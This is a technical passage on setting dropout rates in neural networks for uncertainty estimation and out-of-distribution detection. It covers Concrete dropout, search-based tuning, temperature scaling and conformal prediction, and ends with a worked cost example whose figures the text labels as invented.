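$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{layers}}\left[\frac{l^2}{2(1-p)}\lVert w\rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\right]$$

N is the number of training examples, K is the number of units that dropout can switch off in the layer, and l is a constant that comes from the prior. H(p) is the entropy of a single unit's on-or-off state:

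$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is usually lower at a low dropout rate, because noise makes the training data harder to fit. The entropy term pushes the rate towards 0.5, where H(p) is largest. This term is divided by N, so it matters less as data accumulate. In a layer of 1,000 units, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the entropy term by about 3.7 per example with 100 examples, but by only 0.006 with 60,000. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

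This objective gives little reason to use dropout rates near 0.9. Above 0.5, the entropy term and the weight penalty both favour lower rates. If dropout acts only before the last layer, the usual classification loss does too, because it is convex in the network's raw outputs, so adding noise without changing their mean can only raise the average loss. In that case the best rate can't be above 0.5. The argument is less strict for earlier layers, where noise also changes the average output.

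Gradient descent can't adjust the rate of an ordinary mask, because each unit jumps between fully on and fully off. Concrete dropout replaces the jump with a smooth transition. For each unit it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and removes a fraction z of the unit's activation:

$$z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant t is 0.1 in the code that Gal and colleagues provide. At a dropout rate of 0.2, drawing u = 0.5 removes almost none of the activation, u = 0.78 removes 23%, and u = 0.9 removes almost all. Raising the rate to 0.21 would increase the amount removed at u = 0.78 to 36%. Because this amount changes gradually with the rate, it is possible to calculate during training whether a slightly higher rate would improve the objective.

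Gal and colleagues first tested the method on points scattered around a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero once there were enough training images, but the rates in later layers did not. Larger networks learned higher rates in every layer except the first.

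Concrete dropout had mixed results against hand-tuned dropout. With a final refit of the noise level, its test log-likelihood was better on four of nine regression data sets and worse on five. Without the refit, it was worse on eight of the nine. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, Concrete dropout improved calibration and raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4%.

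The method still requires some manual tuning. For the regression data sets, Gal and colleagues chose the constant that determines l by hand, using validation performance. The method's main advantages are that one training run can set many rates and that the rates can change as data arrive. In an experiment where a system learned to balance a pendulum, the learned rates fell over successive attempts, and the system earned as much reward as one with a fixed rate of 0.1.

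### Search algorithms

A search algorithm can choose rates with fewer training runs than a full grid. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried three:

- **Grey wolf optimisation** keeps a group of candidate settings and repeatedly moves them in relation to the best one found so far.
- **Particle swarm optimisation** moves each candidate towards its own best earlier setting and the best setting of the whole group.
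- **Bayesian optimisation** fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try.

The searches chose the dropout rates and widths of two hidden layers in a small classifier, which received image features from a larger pretrained network. The table shows the results for heart scans with features from ResNet50. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

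| Method | Dropout rates | Layer widths | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MC dropout | – | – | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Grey wolf | 0.24, 0.49 | 255, 46 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian | 0.27, 0.48 | 220, 39 | 98.3% | 1.1% |
| Particle swarm | 0.15, 0.12 | 217, 29 | 98.4% | 1.2% |

All three searches improved on ordinary MC dropout here. Particle swarm produced much lower dropout rates than the other two and did about as well. Perhaps many rates work for this task, or the different layer widths made up for the differences in rate, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

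The searches allowed any dropout rate between 0 and 1, and the rates selected across the data sets were all between 0.12 and 0.51. This is weak evidence against higher rates, because the searches minimised a loss that, as printed, adds the predictive entropy of every input, whether or not the prediction is correct. Minimising that loss favours confident predictions, and therefore probably lower dropout rates.

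Asgharnezhad and colleagues also report the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. When errors are rare, a network can score well on this measure without flagging any of them as uncertain. On the heart scans, ordinary MC dropout scored 94.3%, but a network with the same accuracy that called every prediction certain would have scored 97.1%. None of the experiments included OOD inputs.

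### A different rate for each input

The methods so far choose rates that apply to every input. Rate-In instead sets dropout rates at prediction time, separately for each input.

Setting a separate dropout rate for each input could interfere with OOD detection. Suppose a rule lowers the rate whenever dropout would disturb an input's features too much. An unfamiliar input with fragile features would then get a low rate, and its predictions might agree across dropout passes as closely as those for a familiar input. The chosen rate might then be a better detection score than the disagreement between passes, much as Gupta and colleagues score a question by how many units they can remove before the answer changes. A fair test of per-input rates would compare them with a single rate tuned on the same validation data.

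### Which layers should have dropout

The best place for dropout evidently depends on the network's architecture, so a placement that worked for one network may not suit another. Gal and colleagues note that image classifiers usually have dropout in the final layers, which often contain most of the weights. A grid search they cite found that dropout worked best in the middle layers of Bayesian SegNet, a network that labels the pixels of an image. Their own pixel-labelling network learned the opposite pattern, with higher rates in the second and last layers and almost no dropout in the first and middle ones.

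Verdoja and Kyrki give a reason to avoid dropout just before the output in regression. Dropout there makes the spread of the predictions proportional to the predicted value. All else equal, a house with twice the predicted price has twice the spread, even if the network has seen equally many houses of both kinds. They suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later nonlinear layers can weaken this effect.

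Out-of-distribution detection is another reason to try dropout in earlier layers, because dropout in the last layer can't separate inputs whose features are already the same when they reach it. But noise in early layers passes through the rest of the network and may disrupt predictions on familiar inputs more, so the placement needs to be tuned together with the rate.

### Correcting calibration after training

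Temperature scaling may correct a network's poor calibration without a change to the dropout rate. It divides the raw outputs by a number T before the softmax function. Values of T above 1 make predictions less confident, and values below 1 make them more confident. Practitioners fit T to held-out familiar data after training, usually by maximising the log-likelihood.

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, applied temperature scaling to dropout passes. They kept the dropout rate at 0.2, used normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance as dropout noise, and averaged 25 passes. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.5 to 1.7 percentage points. It helped less where the network was already well calibrated, and on images of house numbers it slightly worsened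 the match between entropy and the error rate.

They also report better OOD detection. They gradually replaced a batch of 100 familiar images with OOD ones and measured the batch's average uncertainty. Before scaling, the average sometimes stopped rising once half the images were OOD, but after scaling it kept rising. This doesn't show that individual OOD images became easier to detect, because the average can rise without changing how the images rank by uncertainty.

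With several passes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, sometimes for the worse. Suppose a two-class network's margin (the difference between its raw outputs) is 2 in all four passes on a familiar input. On an OOD input, the margin is 6 in three passes and −6 in the fourth. The averaged confidence is 88% for the familiar input and 75% for the OOD one, so a detector can tell them apart. With T = 3, the figures become 66% and 69%, so the detector would rank the OOD input as the more familiar of the two. Scaling has hidden the disagreement between passes that the high-dropout proposal relies on. One solution is to use scaled outputs for the stated confidence and unscaled outputs for detection.

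For regression, conformal prediction can correct intervals at any dropout rate. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Reliable Prediction Errors for Deep Neural Networks Using Test-Time Dropout*, used it to predict how strongly molecules affect 24 proteins. For each molecule in a validation set, they ran 100 passes and computed

$$\alpha = \frac{|y-\hat y|}{e^{\sigma}}$$

where y is the true value, $\hat y$ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation across passes. To get 80% intervals, they took the value $\alpha_{80}$ that 80% of validation molecules fall below. The interval for a new molecule then extends $e^{\sigma}\alpha_{80}$ either side of its average prediction. If $\alpha_{80}$ is 0.9, for example, this distance is 1.1 when σ is 0.2 and about 1.5 when σ is 0.5.

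The share of prediction intervals containing the true value, called coverage, closely matched the intended level at every dropout rate tested, from 0.1 to 0.5. Prediction errors were also similar across rates. Coverage couldn't identify the best rate, because conformal prediction guarantees the intended coverage on average at any dropout rate when new molecules resemble the validation ones. The spread of predictions across dropout passes was only weakly related to the actual errors, so intervals can have the right coverage overall without showing which predictions are unreliable.

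### Why different measures favour different rates

Likelihood and calibration depend only on familiar data, so they don't directly constrain how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Two dropout rates can have the same validation likelihood but very different AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Calibration also doesn't require informative predictions. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives each class a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a detector can rank inputs perfectly even if all its probabilities are wrong.

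In the experiments on house values and dialogue requests, the best rate also depended on the goal. Weiss and Tonella were considering a third goal, finding a network's own mistakes, when they advised against raising the rate artificially.

Choosing a dropout rate for OOD detection requires some OOD data separate from the data used in the final test. Otherwise, the reported score will tend to be too high. Suppose nine dropout rates all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the nine measurements will be about 0.83 on average. In practice, the inflation would be smaller because every rate is tested on the same images, so the errors would be partly correlated.

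Tuning on the test set also hides how well the rate works on other kinds of input. A rate chosen to detect house numbers may be worse at detecting unfamiliar animals, but a test that uses only house numbers can't reveal this. Synthetic inputs are an alternative when no OOD examples are available, and Sun and Li tuned DICE on random noise images for this reason. But a network can respond very differently to noise and real photographs, so this works only if the best setting is similar for both.

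### A worked example

Suppose a recycling plant uses an image classifier to sort waste into ten classes. Batteries and other unfamiliar objects sometimes appear on the conveyor belt, and the classifier should flag them for a worker to check. The plant requires at least 93% accuracy on familiar waste. All the numbers here are invented.

The developers could choose the dropout rate as follows:

1. Train several networks at each rate, with different random seeds, and average their results.
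2. Measure accuracy, likelihood and calibration on familiar validation images.
3. Measure AUROC using the same familiar images and a validation set of OOD objects, such as batteries and crockery.
4. Discard rates that miss the accuracy requirement.
5. Choose the remaining rate and alarm threshold with the lowest expected cost.
6. Test the chosen setting once, on new familiar images and different OOD objects, such as toys and cables.

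The classifier answers with dropout off and uses 20 dropout passes, at the training rate, for detection. The validation results are:

| Dropout rate | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.1% | −0.23 | 3.8% | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 94.3% | −0.20 | 2.1% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | −0.22 | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 91.8% | −0.29 | 4.6% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 84.5% | −0.58 | 12.3% | 0.88 |

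Likelihood is best at a dropout rate of 0.3, calibration at 0.5, and AUROC at 0.7. The accuracy requirement rules out 0.7 and 0.9. The choice among the remaining rates need not depend on calibration, which temperature scaling can correct later.

To compare costs, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar. A false alarm costs £2 of a worker's time, and missing an unfamiliar object causes £50 of damage on average. For each dropout rate, the developers consider two thresholds, one that flags 5% of familiar objects and one that flags 15%. The table gives results per 1,000 objects, and its final column covers a plant where a miss costs only £20.

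| Dropout rate | False alarms | Missed OOD objects | Cost if a miss costs £50 | Cost if a miss costs £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 10 | £598 | £298 |
| 0.1 | 147 | 7 | £644 | £434 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 9 | £548 | £278 |
| 0.3 | 147 | 6 | £594 | £414 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 10 | £598 | £298 |
| 0.5 | 147 | 4 | £494 | £374 |

If each miss costs £50, the best choice is a dropout rate of 0.5 with the threshold that raises more alarms. If each miss costs £20, the best choice is a rate of 0.3 with the threshold that raises fewer alarms, even though that rate has a lower AUROC. The best choice changes at about £39 per miss. AUROC alone isn't enough to make this choice, because it averages over all thresholds and the plant will use only one.

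The accuracy requirement also leaves out the cost of sorting mistakes. A dropout rate of 0.5 causes about nine more mistakes per 1,000 objects than a rate of 0.3. If alarms catch none of these extra mistakes and each costs more than about £6, the £54 advantage of 0.5 disappears.

The plant could also train the network at 0.3 and raise the rate only for the detection passes. The answers would keep their 94.3% accuracy at any detection rate, so 0.7 and 0.9 would become candidates again. The developers would have to measure AUROC and costs for each combination of training and detection rates, because the table covers only networks that used the same rate for both.
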